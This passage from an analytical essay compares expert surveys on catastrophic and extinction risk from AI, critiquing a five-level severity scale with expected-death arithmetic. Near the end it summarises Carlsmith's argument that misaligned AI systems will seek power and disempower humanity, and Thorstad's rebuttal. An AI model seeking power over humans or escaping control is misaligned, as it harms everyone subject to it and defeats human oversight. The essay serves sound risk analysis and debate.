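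Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across columns. Permanent authoritarian rule, level 5 under democratic norms, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They do not say the same about extinction, where the mismatch is much larger. Extinction would kill everyone alive today, about 8,300 times as many people as the minimum for level 5, which is the highest level.

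In a worked example, risk A has a 20 percent chance of killing just over a million people, and risk B has a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone. Otherwise neither risk does any harm, but an outcome with no harm still scores 1 because the scale has no zero.

Severity of A: (0.20 × 5) + (0.80 × 1) = 1.80

Severity of B: (0.005 × 5) + (0.995 × 1) = 1.02

Expected deaths from A: 0.20 × 1 million = 200,000

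Expected deaths from B: 0.005 × 8.3 billion = 41.5 million

On the scale, A is clearly worse and B is almost harmless, but B has about 200 times as many expected deaths as A. The calculation includes only people alive now, so this reversal does not depend on longtermism.

Another problem is that averaging the levels treats each step on the scale as equally large. A 50% chance that everyone dies, with no harm otherwise, has a severity of (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 1) = 3, the same as a certainty of between 1 and 99 casualties. Presumably no member of the panel thinks these are equally bad.

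"Catastrophic" can also describe fairly ordinary events. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall. Others wrote that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks already cost more than $20 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over five years. The 12.8 percent for false information may therefore reflect fraud more than mass death. The study does not show a one in five chance that AI will kill a million people by 2030.

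The scale has a reasonable defence. The experts already had to rate up to 24 risks in two scenarios, and more levels would have made the survey harder to finish. A regulator who only wants to know which risks are intolerable may not need to distinguish between a million deaths and a billion. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would consider a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable, and most of the listed risks are already intolerable by that standard. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

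The defence is weaker when the purpose is to set priorities, as it was in this study. If one in a hundred of the catastrophes caused by AI systems pursuing their own goals ended in extinction, a 17 percent chance of catastrophe would mean a 0.17 percent chance of extinction, or about 14 million expected deaths. If every catastrophe caused by false information killed a million people, which is probably too high, that risk would have 128,000 expected deaths. A risk outside the top five would then have about a hundred times as many expected deaths as one inside it. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, but the experts had no way to give their own.

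### Surveys that ask about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers about the worst outcomes more directly. According to its *FAQ*, it ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 edition, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. In answer to one question, they gave a median probability of 5 percent that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

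*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that estimates ranged from 0 to 100 percent among the 1,321 people who answered that question. DailyAI reported that AI Impacts asked about very bad outcomes in four ways and that, depending on the question, 37.8 to 51.4 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

The question covers more than extinction. A researcher who saw a 1 percent chance that everyone would die and a 4 percent chance that machines would permanently rule over living people should have answered 5 percent. The answer is therefore closer to an estimate of existential risk, and the chance of extinction alone must be the same or lower. The question also set no time limit for these outcomes.

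Small changes in wording affected the results, which is a reason for caution. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome, but only where it happened because humans could not control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent. That was higher than for the broader question, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The two groups may have differed by chance, but it seems more likely that mentioning loss of control brought a vivid story to mind. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the question. Their answers are hardly separate evidence, since models learn from texts in which people argue about this subject.

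The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined extinction more strictly, as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, debated their estimates and tried to persuade each other. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for a roughly 3 percent chance of extinction from AI this century, which was the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent.

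For a newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, rather than about extinction. The experts answered in May and June 2026 for two hypothetical scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

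| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% (slow) or 1% (rapid) |
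| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 2100 | 3% (experts) or 0.38% (superforecasters) |

The figure from Saeri and colleagues is a mean and the others are medians, and a few very high answers can pull a mean well above the median. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 90 percent, the median is 5 percent but the mean is 13.5 percent. The panels also differ, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

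Even so, the institute's figures show what the scale misses. A 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030 means at least 8.3 million expected deaths, or about 660,000 in the slow world. If every catastrophe from dangerous capabilities killed exactly a million people, the expected deaths would be 215,000. Losing a tenth of humanity is far less likely than the catastrophes in the Delphi study, but it could still account for most of the expected deaths.

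### Do experts disagree about harm or about the facts?

People could produce very different lists of AI risks even if they agreed completely about what is bad. Someone who thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everyone will leave extinction off the list, whatever they count as harm.

Timing alone could explain some of the difference. In the rapid world, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought the death of a tenth of humanity was ten times as likely by 2100 as by 2030. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because a longer period would have made the answers more speculative. That is a sensible reason, but an expert who expected extinction in the 2040s had to disregard it.

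In their comments, the Delphi panelists also often disagreed about how AI might do harm. One expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete work that takes a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough to carry out sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another thought AI tools could not yet create goals of their own. A third expected many narrow systems that would each do limited damage, and so gave less weight to extreme outcomes. In the institute's survey, some forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to act first.

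Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure the sources of such disputes. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series with many scientists and technology executives as guests. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. For each of these contradictory pairs, they used the models to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

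| Kind of root disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Can good AI systems make the failures of bad ones recoverable? | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | 25.7% |
| Factual | Does the history of countermeasures apply to disasters that allow no second chance? | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | How bad or good is an outcome? | 11.1% |

The remaining 4 percent or so concerned definitions. The first three examples come from a comparison of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether the technology will develop gradually and whether people could recover from its failures.

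This is good evidence that public arguments about whether AI will kill everyone are mostly not about values. Koçak and colleagues could detect disputes about values when they occurred. They found that about a third of the disagreements in the podcast's debate about AI companions were evaluative, because people differed over what makes a relationship good. An earlier project brought opposing experts on AI risk together for months but produced little agreement. It also found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

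The exact percentages have several limitations. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 arguments, so the same arguments recur in many pairs. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of a sample of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check how disagreements were sorted into kinds. Speakers also left 42.5 percent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them.

More importantly, the comparison sets optimists against pessimists, who disagree about whether a disaster will happen. It does not pair two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, where one thinks preventing it should be the world's first priority and the other would rather spend the money on stopping discriminatory software. Those two might disagree mainly about harm, and both could sincerely call extinction unacceptable. LeCun and Yampolskiy's agreement also does not show whether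 they object to the deaths of the living, the loss of later lives or both.

The philosophical argument for expecting a catastrophe has a similar balance of facts and values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on their own.
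2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over humans.
5. This will end with all of humanity losing power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The first five claims are about technology and behaviour, and a person could reject any of them without having a view about the unborn. Thorstad himself disputes the reasoning behind the third and fourth. Power would be useful for almost any goal, but it does not follow that an AI system would pursue it by any means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that a chatbot he told to cure cancer as quickly as possible refused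 to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. That refusal is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do, but he is right to distinguish what is useful to an agent from what the agent will do.

Population ethics matters directly only to the sixth claim. Thorstad notes that one could deny that claim by taking a view like Narveson's, or by expecting our descendants to suffer. Denying it removes the loss of later lives from the argument but not the deaths of the living, so the other five claims would still matter a great deal.

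Disagreement about probability therefore explains much of why some people worry about extinction and others do not, but it explains less about priorities if one counts expected deaths. A 20 percent chance of a million deaths has the same expected deaths as a chance of extinction of about 1 in 40,000. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent, spread evenly over the rest of the century, is about 1 in 4,000 for any five years. Even this sceptical estimate would therefore give extinction about ten times as many expected deaths as the 20 percent chance of a million deaths.

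Some short-term estimates are low enough to reverse that order. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent that AI will cause about 800 million deaths by 2030. That is between 80,000 and 2.8 million expected deaths, and the lower figure is less than the 200,000 from the more ordinary disaster. Someone who accepts the lower figure and cares only about the next few years has a good reason to leave extinction off a list, whatever they think about harm.

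Saeri and colleagues do not break down the ratings of the 24 risks by profession. Such a breakdown would be useful because lawyers, social scientists and machine learning researchers may have learned to think about harm in different ways. Among panel members who gave an employer, about 45 percent worked at universities, 24 percent at other research organisations and only 4 percent at the companies that build the most advanced AI. A breakdown would show whether some professions expect more catastrophes than others. It would not show how they rank extinction, because experts worried about a million deaths and experts worried about the end of humanity would both have put their points on level 5.
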